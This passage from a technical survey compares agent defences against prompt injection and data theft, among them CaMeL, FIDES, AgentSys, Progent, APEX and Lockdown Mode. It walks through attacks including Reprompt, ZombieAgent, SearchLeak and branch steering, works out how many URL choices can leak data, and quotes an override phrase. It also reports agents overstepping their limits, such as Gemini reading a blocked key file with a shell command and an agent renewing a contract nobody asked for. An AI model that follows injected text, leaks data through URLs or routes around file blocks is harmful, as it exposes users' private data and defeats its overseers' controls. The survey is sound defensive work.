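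Sometimes the agent can't choose its next step without knowing what a variable contains. It can open the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted from then on, or ask the separate model for a yes-or-no answer. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could let even consequential actions depend on such an answer, because it carries only one bit of untrusted information. That exception is less safe against a server that keeps replying, because twenty answers allow 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations. The server could still steer the agent only among actions the agent was willing to consider.

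FIDES guarantees that private data doesn't flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions, and Costa and colleagues think a rule covering such inferences would be too restrictive to be practical. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises this omission, arguing that attackers can leak data efficiently through an agent's choices, and develops a formal guarantee that covers such leaks.

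### AgentSys

Wen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTSYS*, separate the models in another way. They keep raw tool output out of the main agent's memory without tracking a label for every value:

1. Before calling a tool, the main agent declares which fields it wants back, such as a name and an email address, and whether each is text, a number or a yes-or-no value.
2. A temporary worker agent reads the raw output and fills in the fields. It doesn't receive the user's request or the main conversation.
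3. If the worker wants to call another tool that could change something, a validator model compares the call with the user's request. The validator doesn't receive the raw output.
4. If the validator refuses, another model removes text that looks like instructions and the worker tries again, up to a limit.
5. The main agent receives the worker's answer, and the system discards the worker's memory.

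This limits how long an injection can work. In an ordinary agent, a planted instruction stays in the prompt and can take effect at any later step. In AgentDojo tasks with four tool calls, injections succeeded 60.5% of the time when they first appeared after the first call and 15.4% when they first appeared after the second.

AgentSys doesn't give the kind of guarantee that CaMeL and FIDES do, because a text field can contain an instruction, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge. The final check is also weaker than the term "schema-validated" suggests, since the main agent accepts any valid JSON, even with extra fields. Wen and colleagues wrote an attack that told the worker to add a field of the attacker's choosing, which raised the attack success rate from 0.78% to 1.43%. An automated attacker that refined its text after failures reached 2.06%.

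### Security and lost usefulness

The table shows how many harmless tasks agents completed and how many attacks succeeded, with and without each defence. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks that require the agent to change its plan. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that corrupt the user's task instead of replacing it.

| Test and model | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
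|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | FIDES | 84% → 50% | 152 → 0 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | AgentSys | 63.5% → 64.4% | 30.7% → 0.8% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | CaMeL | 63.5% → 30.0% | 30.7% → 0% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | CaMeL | 53.3% → 0% | 37.8% → 0% |
| *Beyond Instruction Override*, average of five models | CaMeL | 95.3% → 13.3% | 17.0% → 1.3% |

The FIDES completion rates are simple averages over AgentDojo's four groups of tasks. Adding the two rules to an ordinary agent, without hiding anything in variables, lowered the rate to 42%, so using variables recovered some of the loss. When FIDES ran without its policies, 21 attacks succeeded instead of zero, because nothing stopped the agent from opening untrusted variables and carrying on.

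CaMeL's usefulness varies widely. Tallam and Miller cite a 67% completion rate on AgentDojo, more than twice what Wen and colleagues measured with GPT-4o-mini. A small model may be worse at writing a correct program in advance. The type of task matters too. CaMeL's low attack success rates are less impressive where the agent completed almost no tasks, because such an agent is also unlikely to complete an attacker's task.

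The models in these tests are old by late 2026. Stronger models should lose less performance, since most of the difficulty is in planning and using variables correctly. FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68% when it used OpenAI's o1 instead of GPT-4o.

Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom worked on FIDES, argue that completion rates understate the benefit of labels. Many agents ask the user to approve every consequential action, whereas an agent that uses labels needs to ask only when an action would break a rule. Their successor to FIDES, PRUDENTIA, tells the model about the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without asking the user anything, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked about every consequential action.

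Foerster and colleagues adapted both designs to agents that control a computer by reading the screen and clicking. Their planning model writes a program with a branch for each situation it expects, such as a cookie notice. The CaMeL version kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models and used 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent. The FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it sent the full history to the planning model at every step.

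### The Reprompt chain with labels

Suppose Copilot had used labels when the Reprompt link arrived. Fetching a web address counts as sending data, and the attacker's server is not authorised to read the user's data. As in PRUDENTIA, a request may go ahead if it satisfies either rule. Each row of the table assumes that the earlier requests got through.

| Turn | Source of the instruction | Data in the address | If the link's prompt counts as the user's | If the link's prompt counts as untrusted |
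|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The link | Username | Allowed | Blocked |
| 2 | The server's first reply | Local time | Blocked, unless the time is labelled public | Blocked, unless the time is labelled public |
| 3 | The server's second reply | City and country | Blocked | Blocked |
| 4 | The server's third reply | Everything Copilot has learned about the user | Blocked | Blocked |
| 5 | The server's fourth reply | Summary of the last conversation | Blocked | Blocked |

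If the system trusts the link's prompt, the first request satisfies the trusted-action rule. The prompt names the server and contains an instruction to send the username there, so the system treats sharing the username as the user's intent.

At turn 2, FIDES would put the server's reply in a variable. Copilot would have to open the variable to follow the reply, which would make the conversation untrusted. The next request would then fail both rules if it contained private data. Even with the wrong label on the first prompt, the system could stop the chain after one item, regardless of how politely the server worded its reply.

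An attacker who knew this could put every request in the link instead of having the server send them. Copilot would then treat the requests for the time, the location and the last conversation as the user's own. But a monitor that read the first prompt could find them all, so labels and first-prompt scanning work better together than either does alone.

Requiring both rules would also block the first request, as long as the server stayed off the list of authorised readers. But people often need to send private data to someone new, and the simplest way to authorise a recipient is to name them in the request. If the system accepts this as authorisation, the link can authorise the attacker's server in the same way.

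CaMeL's planning model would have trouble turning "do what the address says" into a program, because it can't base a plan on instructions it hasn't read. The attacker could instead ask for a loop that fetches the page, extracts the next address and the name of the requested item, looks up that item, and repeats. The planning model might write this program, and control-flow integrity would then protect the attacker's plan from interference. Only the policy on web requests could stop the loop, by rejecting an address that came from an untrusted page. Foerster and colleagues left such policies out of their tests, so their results are little evidence of how CaMeL would handle this attack.

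AgentSys would probably do worse. Its validator checks only the workers' tool calls, so the main agent could send the username unchecked. If the main agent then asked for a text field containing the next step, the worker could pass the server's instruction straight back.

If the first prompt is on a web page instead, AgentSys has another potential gap. It validates a worker's tool call only if the tool could change something. If it classes both reading email and fetching web pages as read-only, a hijacked worker could read an email and then leak its contents in the address of a page it fetches, without the validator running.

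### Prompts filled from links

A provenance system that labels messages by where they arrive would label Reprompt's first prompt as the user's own words, and every later check would rely on that wrong label. Kolluri and colleagues state that PRUDENTIA isn't meant to stop attacks placed in the user's prompt or hostile tool descriptions, such as the Deadbugz server's. Provenance labels therefore don't replace pinning or signing tool definitions.

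Tallam and Miller identify this gap in CaMeL and mention phishing as a way to exploit it. They propose a screening step that checks the reputation of web addresses, looks for phrases such as "ignore all previous", and measures how unusual the text is. The last two checks again judge the wording. Reprompt's bird puzzle contained no such phrase, and a newly registered server may have no bad reputation.

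Labelling the prompt by its true source would be more reliable. Costa and colleagues treat user messages as trusted by default, but their design allows other labels. An assistant could use this for prompts from links:

1. The chat page records that a link supplied the text, and sends that record to the provider with the prompt.
2. The provider labels the prompt untrusted.
3. The assistant can still answer in the chat and read public pages, as long as it puts no private data in the addresses.
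4. If the prompt leads to a consequential action or would send private data out, the assistant pauses. It shows the user the full prompt and the proposed action.
5. The prompt becomes trusted only if the user confirms it.

Most harmless links would work as before, because answering a question about the weather, for example, doesn't require sending private data out. The attack would also stop if the victim closed the tab, since nobody would be there to confirm. As with saving to memory, the surrounding program, not the model, has to request the confirmation.

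Some users would confirm a hostile prompt anyway. Pasted text is even harder to handle, because a chat page can detect a paste but not whether the text is the user's own notes or a stranger's instructions. Treating all pasted text as untrusted would interrupt a lot of ordinary work.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes how the same mistake can occur when one agent delegates work to another. A CaMeL agent can copy a value from a tool result into its instructions for a second agent, whose planning model then treats outside text as a trusted request. The proposed fix, Multi-CaMeL, keeps such values separate from the instructions and passes their labels along with them.

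### Tasks that need outside instructions

Users often want an agent to follow a setup guide, complete a form or work through a colleague's to-do list, but the trusted-action rule assumes that instructions from strangers should have no authority. FIDES failed many of AgentDojo's banking tasks for this reason. The agent had to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file blocked the payment.

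According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn do, and each includes at least one helpful outside instruction, such as a checkout page that tells the user to log in first. CaMeL completed none of the tasks with any of the four models in the main test, because the program it wrote at the start couldn't include steps that became known only later. Li and colleagues conclude that nearly all existing defences are far from ready for real-world use.

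Loosening the rules brings back some of the danger. *AutoDojo* (2026) compared tasks in which the user specified everything with tasks that left the agent to work out what to do. In shopping tasks, attacks succeeded at most 15.3% of the time under any defence tested when the user specified everything, but up to 77.8% when the user left the action open. GitHub tasks showed a similar difference, but everyday tasks such as managing email did not.

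PRUDENTIA lets the user endorse a piece of outside text, which changes its label to trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' example, an email contains a ten-item to-do list, and the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But endorsement gives the text much more power, because an instruction hidden among the ten items would also become trusted.

Endorsement suits a fixed document better than a remote server. A user who endorses the first page of an online guide has not endorsed the second, so the agent would have to ask again for every page the server sends. If the user could endorse the whole server in advance, any later change to its text would also be labeled trusted.

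*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that signed documentation could justify looser limits. An agent might follow a software company's signed setup guide when installing that company's product, but not when handling the user's email.

### Untrusted labels in long sessions

Labels usually only become stricter as a session goes on. If each tool result had an independent 10% chance of being untrusted, a session with 20 results would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of containing at least one untrusted result. An agent that read every result directly would need approval for every consequential action after the first untrusted one. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything.

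Hiding untrusted text in variables delays this only until the agent has to read one. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent that reads a page from an untrusted site can no longer write to places reserved for trusted data. To keep its trusted label, the main agent can have a temporary subagent read the page instead. The subagent can still use any tools the rules allow.

Private data spreads the same way. Once an agent has read one private document, a cautious system treats everything it writes as private, including a harmless question to a search engine. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes a system that logs which private records the agent has read. Before a message leaves, a separate checker compares it with those records, looking for paraphrases and coded references as well as copies. This lets more harmless messages through, but the checker relies on a language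 model, which could miss a well-disguised leak.

Labels also have to persist across sessions. In HiddenLayer's attack on OpenClaw, instructions from a web page became part of the next session's system prompt. If the system had stored that text with a label marking it as untrusted, the next session could have continued to treat it that way.

### Harm through data values alone

An attacker can misdirect an agent with false data instead of an instruction. In one of Zhang and colleagues' cases, a user asks an agent to settle a buyer's complaint and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The authorised refund in the record is $899.99, but the buyer's evidence falsely gives it as $1,074.99. The agent makes the payment the user asked for with the expected tool, but pays $175 too much.

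Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,433 attacks of this kind for 90 cases. Defences that look for instructions stopped some of these attacks better than others. One that removes suspicious passages reduced the success rate of direct orders from 15.0% to 2.4%, but reduced that of false statements about the current situation only from 18.6% to 12.1%. Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls to those that fit the task, barely helped, because a refund for the wrong amount still uses an allowed tool.

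Labels can prevent this if a policy says where each important value must come from. Zhang and colleagues set up CaMeL to accept amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, and it let through 1.3% of the attacks. But someone has to decide which source has authority over which value, and a simple trusted label isn't always enough, since a buyer is the right source for the reason for a complaint but not for the size of the refund.

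A remote server can use false values to bring an agent to it in the first place. Foerster and colleagues placed fake cookie notices inside advertisements. The planning model had included a step to close cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and landed on the attacker's site. The researchers call this branch steering because the attacker makes the agent take the wrong branch of a valid plan without adding a step. Checking the page's code stopped only some of the fake notices. Asking a second model to confirm each click didn't reliably catch them without also blocking legitimate clicks.

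## Limiting tools and outgoing requests

Even if the model obeys an undetected injection, the agent can do only what its tools and network connection allow, so a defender can limit the damage without recognising the attack. In the Reprompt chain, Copilot's web fetches brought in the attacker's instructions and sent out the stolen data, so restricting fetches can cut off both.

### Permissions for each task and tool call

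Least privilege is a long-standing security principle that a program should have only the access its current job requires. For example, an assistant that summarises email doesn't need to be able to send it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this principle to individual tool calls.

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and can set conditions on the inputs, such as a fixed recipient. Ordinary program code compares every call with the list, checking the forbidding rules first, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent gets an error message after a blocked call and continues with the task.

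Writing such a list by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model drafts it from the user's task and proposes changes as the agent learns more. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice sent by email:

1. The first policy allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The model proposes adding tools to read email, look up the account and post to Slack.
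3. The agent finds the account name, and the model narrows the Slack rule to that recipient.
4. One of the recent emails contains an injection telling the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the call.

A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, compares each proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. Let A(P) be the set of calls that P allows. If A(P′) ⊆ A(P), the new policy allows nothing that the old one didn't, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change, such as the one in step 2, needs approval. An injection that manipulates the drafting model therefore can't add a permission without approval.

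With GPT-4o as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another injection benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These results assume a careless user who approves every new permission. On AgentDojo, the initial policy alone reduced the rate to 2.5%, and the rate fell to zero when a person reviewed every expansion of the policy. Only 6% of proposed changes needed approval.

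*APEX* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports a similar AgentDojo result for Progent but a much worse one on part of ASB, where 14.3% of attacks succeeded and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 88% to 53%. The two teams used different models. ASB is also difficult because many of the attackers' tools have names and descriptions similar to those of legitimate tools.

Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is honest, so a policy drafted from Reprompt's first prompt would probably allow requests to the attacker's server. In their AgentDojo tests, they also allowed harmless-looking read-only tools in every task. A web fetch can send data as well as read it, so a policy against remote-server attacks has to treat every live fetch as an outgoing message.

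Limits on individual calls can also allow an action that goes beyond the task. In an example from OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody asked it to enter into a contract.

### Keeping private data away from the web

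Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts combinations of abilities. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties should be supervised, for example by a person who approves its actions. Meta's rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but its third property also covers actions such as deleting a file.

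| Agent | Abilities it keeps | How the developer restricts the remaining one |
|---|---|---|
| Travel assistant | A and B | The user confirms every booking or payment, and the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| Web research assistant | A and C | The browser has no signed-in accounts, and the agent gets little private information |
| Internal coding agent | B and C | A filter admits only data from trusted authors |

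Copilot had all three abilities during Reprompt. It read the server's replies, had access to the user's past conversations and could send web requests.

An agent can switch combinations during a session if the order is right. It could browse the web first, then permanently turn off outside communication before opening private files. Any injection it had read would still be in its context but couldn't make the agent send the files anywhere. The reverse order is dangerous, because the private data would already be in the context when the agent went online.

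ZombieAgent, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT, exploited a one-way separation between ChatGPT's memory and its connected apps. According to Radware, ChatGPT couldn't use its memory after using a connected app such as Gmail in the same chat, but it could read its memory first and then use the app. The researchers planted a rule in memory that made ChatGPT open a particular email before answering each message. The email contained the instructions for the theft.

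Meta acknowledges that some useful agents don't fit the rule, including background processes where human approval is disruptive or ineffective. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes while its user sleeps is one of these.

### Which addresses an agent may open

Willison thinks the outgoing channel is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. The table compares four ways to restrict it for web browsing.

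| Rule | What it stops | How data can still leave | Ordinary uses it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open only trusted domains | Direct requests to an unknown server | Through a trusted site that redirects, relays or stores it | Visiting small or new sites |
| Don't construct addresses | Adding private data to an address | Through the choice of ready-made addresses | Searching within a site or filling in some forms |
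| Open only addresses already known to be public | Newly created addresses, including ones made for a single victim | Through the choice of addresses the attacker published earlier | Opening new pages and private sharing links |
| Read only cached copies | All live page requests | Through tools other than browsing | Checking current prices or breaking news |

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains why a list of trusted domains isn't enough. Many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at an attacker's. A short list also produces frequent warnings, which can train people to click through them.

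OpenAI instead checks the exact address. A separate crawler, with no access to users' conversations or accounts, builds an index of public addresses. ChatGPT can automatically open any address in the index. For other addresses, the system tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

This check would stop most of the Reprompt chain, because an address that Copilot had just filled in with the user's city or a summary of their last conversation would almost certainly not be in the index. But it doesn't stop the attacker's instructions from coming in. An attacker can publish an address, wait for the crawler to record it, and then return different instructions on every visit. OpenAI says the check doesn't guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy.

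Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* adds that, as far as Rehberger knows, ChatGPT also accepts any address in the user's own message. If the service treats a prompt from a link as the user's message, the attacker could get the first visit approved by putting its address in that prompt. Later addresses containing new personal data would still fail the check.

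### How much a choice of addresses can reveal

An agent that can't alter an address can still send information by choosing which one to open. If it can choose freely among N addresses, one request can reveal up to log₂ N bits, and k requests can reveal up to k × log₂ N bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, each request can reveal one character, or about 5.2 bits.

The table shows how many requests it would take to send a 16-digit number, which contains about 53 bits if every digit is random.

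| Allowed addresses | Most bits per request | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 54 |
| 36 | 5.2 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 6 |
| 1,000,000 | 19.9 | 3 |

This counts only which addresses the agent opens. The timing of the requests could reveal more.

ZombieAgent used this method with ready-made addresses. Radware supplied one address for each letter and digit, and another for a space. To keep the characters in order, it prepared a separate set for each position, so a string of ten letters or digits required 360 addresses.

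Checking addresses against a public index makes this harder, because the attacker has to get them indexed first. But Embrace The Red points out that a larger website or blog probably already has 36 indexed pages, and that an attacker could use thousands for a bigger vocabulary.

Rehberger suggests caching responses for a few minutes or preventing the agent from opening the same address twice in a session. If the agent can open each of 36 addresses only once, in any order, it can leak at most about 140 bits in total, or roughly 27 letters and digits. An attacker who can get enough pages indexed can avoid this limit by using separate addresses for each position, as ZombieAgent did.

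Limiting the number of requests also helps. Ten requests to a site with 1,000 indexed pages can reveal at most about 100 bits. That could still be enough for a short password, and an attacker with several sites could get more.

### Trusted services that pass data on

A trusted domain can deliver data to an attacker even if its owner is honest. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes a one-click attack of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search. A link ran a prompt that made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put an email's title in an image address. The victim's browser requested the image before Copilot's safeguard had turned the response into harmless text.

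The browser could load images only from approved domains, which included Bing. Bing's image search accepts the address of an image, and Microsoft's servers then fetch the image. The attacker's image address contained the stolen title, so Bing's request delivered the title to the attacker. A monitor on the device could have recorded only a request to Bing. Microsoft has patched the flaw, which it rated critical.

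Willison has collected other cases in which data left through an approved domain.

| Product | Approved domain | How an attacker could get the data |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman, an email app | Google Docs | A Google form stored data from the request |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's API | The agent uploaded files using the attacker's API key |
| Google Antigravity, a coding tool | webhook.site | The site logs incoming requests for whoever created the page |
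| Salesforce Agentforce | An expired domain | Anyone could register the domain, and the researchers did |

The attacker's instructions can also come through a trusted domain, as in Rehberger's GitHub-based channel to ChatGPT. Taler recommends checking approved domains for services that fetch user-supplied addresses. The cases above suggest also checking for services that store submitted data or let strangers open accounts.

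If an agent runs commands, a company can confine it to a sandbox, an isolated environment with access only to selected files and network destinations. The restriction has to cover the whole environment. When Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file of passwords and keys, Gemini read it with a shell command.

Network rules can cover HTTP methods (types of web request) as well as domains. Codex's settings, shown in OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), let developers choose which methods the agent can use. Blocking the methods used for uploads could stop an attack like the one on Claude Cowork, but not one that puts data in the address of an ordinary page request. A company could also route API traffic through a proxy that accepts only the company's own keys.

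Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxes safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring. Sandboxes also don't control programs that run outside them. PromptArmor warns that messaging apps can fetch a preview of any link an agent writes, which sends out any data in the link even if nobody clicks it. OpenClaw was exposed to this by default when used through Telegram.

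### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. When it is on, ChatGPT can read only cached web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. An attacker's server therefore receives no request when ChatGPT reads a page, and can't send new instructions in response. The page could still contain an injection that was there when it was cached.

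According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, stops ChatGPT from retrieving web images or downloading files for analysis, and prevents code written in Canvas, its editing workspace, from using the network. Search results may also be out of date. Willison (2026) thought the design looked really good because it removes outgoing requests instead of relying on the model to recognise an attack.

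In workspaces managed by an organisation, Lockdown Mode doesn't automatically turn off connected apps. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling actions that write data where an attacker might see it. Lockdown Mode also doesn't affect Codex's network access, and users can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. OpenAI says the setting substantially reduces the risk of data theft but isn't guaranteed to prevent it.

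### A policy that stops the Reprompt chain

The following policy combines Meta's one-way switch with a public index and a limit on requests. "Private data" includes the user's name, local time, location, memory, past conversations, email and files. The program around the model enforces the rules, and the model can't change them.

```
at the start of a session:
    web access = on
    private data = off

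when the assistant asks for private data:
    web access = off until the session ends
    private data = on

before every outgoing request, including redirects,
images and link previews:
    if web access is off, block it
    if the exact address is not in the public index, block it
    if the session has already sent 10 requests to this site, block it
    otherwise, allow it
```

Reprompt's first prompt told Copilot to put the username in an address. Under this policy, Copilot would have to ask for the username, which would turn off web access before it could send the request. If it contacted the server first, the index check would probably block the visit. Even if the attacker had got the address indexed, following the server's request for the local time would turn off web access. Retrying wouldn't help, because the rules would give the same result each time.

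The policy would also stop many legitimate tasks:

- checking the weather in a city saved in the assistant's memory
- tracking a parcel using a number from an email
- researching the people in a calendar appointment
- opening a private sharing link or a page published that morning
- following an online setup guide with more than ten pages

Users could get around some of these restrictions. To check the weather, they could start a new session and type the city themselves. The parcel's tracking page would probably still fail the index check, so they would have to open it in a browser. The policy doesn't protect private information that the user types into a web session, except by limiting how much an attacker can extract through the choice of addresses.

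### APEX and checks on each action

Instead of banning whole combinations of tools, *APEX* works out what each task permits and checks actions just before they take effect:

1. Before the agent reads any outside content, a language model turns the user's request into a contract. The contract lists the permitted actions and where the inputs to each may come from. It doesn't change during the task.
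2. When the agent proposes an action with an outside effect, APEX traces each input back through the contract and the recorded tool results. It rejects the action if it can't justify every input.
3. APEX also replaces selected pieces of outside content with unique markers, in places where the permitted task wouldn't use them. If a marker appears in a proposed action, the agent has used information that the task didn't call for.
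4. After a rejection, APEX repairs the action, gives the remaining work to a fresh agent without the suspicious content, or stops.

In the paper's example, an injection makes an agent add a recipient to an email and include bank details from the wrong rows of a table. Sending the email is part of the task, but the contract doesn't support the added recipient or those bank details, so APEX blocks the email.

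The researchers compared APEX with 13 other defences on six benchmarks, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the agent. No attack succeeded against APEX on five of the benchmarks, and 0.56% of attacks succeeded on the sixth, SkillInject, which hides instructions in skills. The table shows results for four of them.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with APEX | User's task completed under attack |
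|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 17.0% → 0% | 73.8% → 80.3% |
| ASB, injections in tool results | 59.8% → 0% | 71.2% → 85.1% |
| MCPTox, hostile MCP tools | 36.2% → 0% | 41.3% → 75.5% |
| SkillInject | 28.9% → 0.56% | 83.3% → 78.9% |

Nearly all the protection on ASB came from the contract check. Without it, 57.6% of attacks succeeded, while removing the markers made no difference. Both helped on MCPTox, where attacks succeeded 6.5% of the time without the markers and 4.2% without the contract check.

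APEX also stopped every attack in tests with three adaptive methods. Judging by the percentages, the test on skills had only 44 cases, so the attacks' true success rate could be as high as about 7%. The three methods are older than APEX, and an attacker who had studied its markers might do better.

Like Progent, *APEX* assumes that the user's request is honest, so a contract drafted from Reprompt's link could authorise the first theft. Like CaMeL, it has trouble with tasks that depend on outside instructions, such as carrying out the to-do list in an email. APEX uses the names of MCP tools to decide which ones only retrieve information, and exempts those from the check on outside effects. A web-fetching tool could be exempted this way, leaving Reprompt's channel open.

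### Approval fatigue

Asking the user before each risky action would allow more legitimate tasks than a ban. But people who see many requests stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for safe commands, so the figure alone doesn't show that users are careless.

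A test with dangerous commands provides stronger evidence. Hyrax reports Anthropic's finding that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline over the session. It still missed about one in nine, which matters if an attacker can retry.

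Setting permission rules in advance doesn't help much if they only require the agent to ask the user. In a user study from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), one group wrote their own rules, but only 26 of the 140 settled a decision in advance. The rest left the decision until the agent was running. In this group, 148 actions that went beyond the task still took place, and users had approved 133 of them. A flat ban on the study's private-data actions would have blocked all the excessive ones and none that the tasks needed. For three other kinds of action, a ban could have blocked useful work.

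Permission prompts often don't give users enough information to decide whether to approve an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a similar problem with web tools. Approving "web search" can cover every later request, and many interfaces shorten web addresses, which can hide stolen data in them.

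OpenAI's Safe Url looks for information from the conversation in outgoing requests. If it finds any, it either blocks the request or shows the user exactly what ChatGPT would send and asks for confirmation. Showing the user this information is much more useful than just asking whether ChatGPT may open a website.

Even a clear confirmation prompt can mislead a user when each step is harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself. For example, a user might reasonably share their city with a website, but not if the prompt showed that the site already had their name and local time. The prompt should therefore list what the server has already received.

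Attackers can also cause approval fatigue deliberately. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind anticipates this tactic. A remote server is well placed to use it, because it can trigger a series of harmless requests before asking for anything sensitive. Limiting the number of approval prompts per task, and ending the task when it reaches the limit, would make this harder.

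### Harm when no data can leave

Blocking every outgoing request doesn't stop an injection from deleting files on the user's device. A task that only needs to read files should have read-only access. For tasks that change files, the agent can work on a copy, with backups that it can't alter. A kernel-layer monitor such as Argus can also block some deletions.

Payments need limits outside the model. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker whose employer caps refunds because customers may deceive the worker. Willison recommends giving coding agents credentials only for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker who takes over the agent could still waste money, but only up to the limit.

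False answers are harder to prevent. OpenAI warns that a malicious instruction in an uploaded file can make ChatGPT give a wrong answer even in Lockdown Mode. In its ZombieAgent research, Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful medical advice. Lockdown Mode leaves memory on, so a false memory planted earlier could still affect answers. Requiring approval for changes to memory could prevent some false memories, but tool permissions can't stop a model from writing a false answer, because the model must be able to answer. For medical or financial decisions, users need to check facts against a source that the agent can't change.
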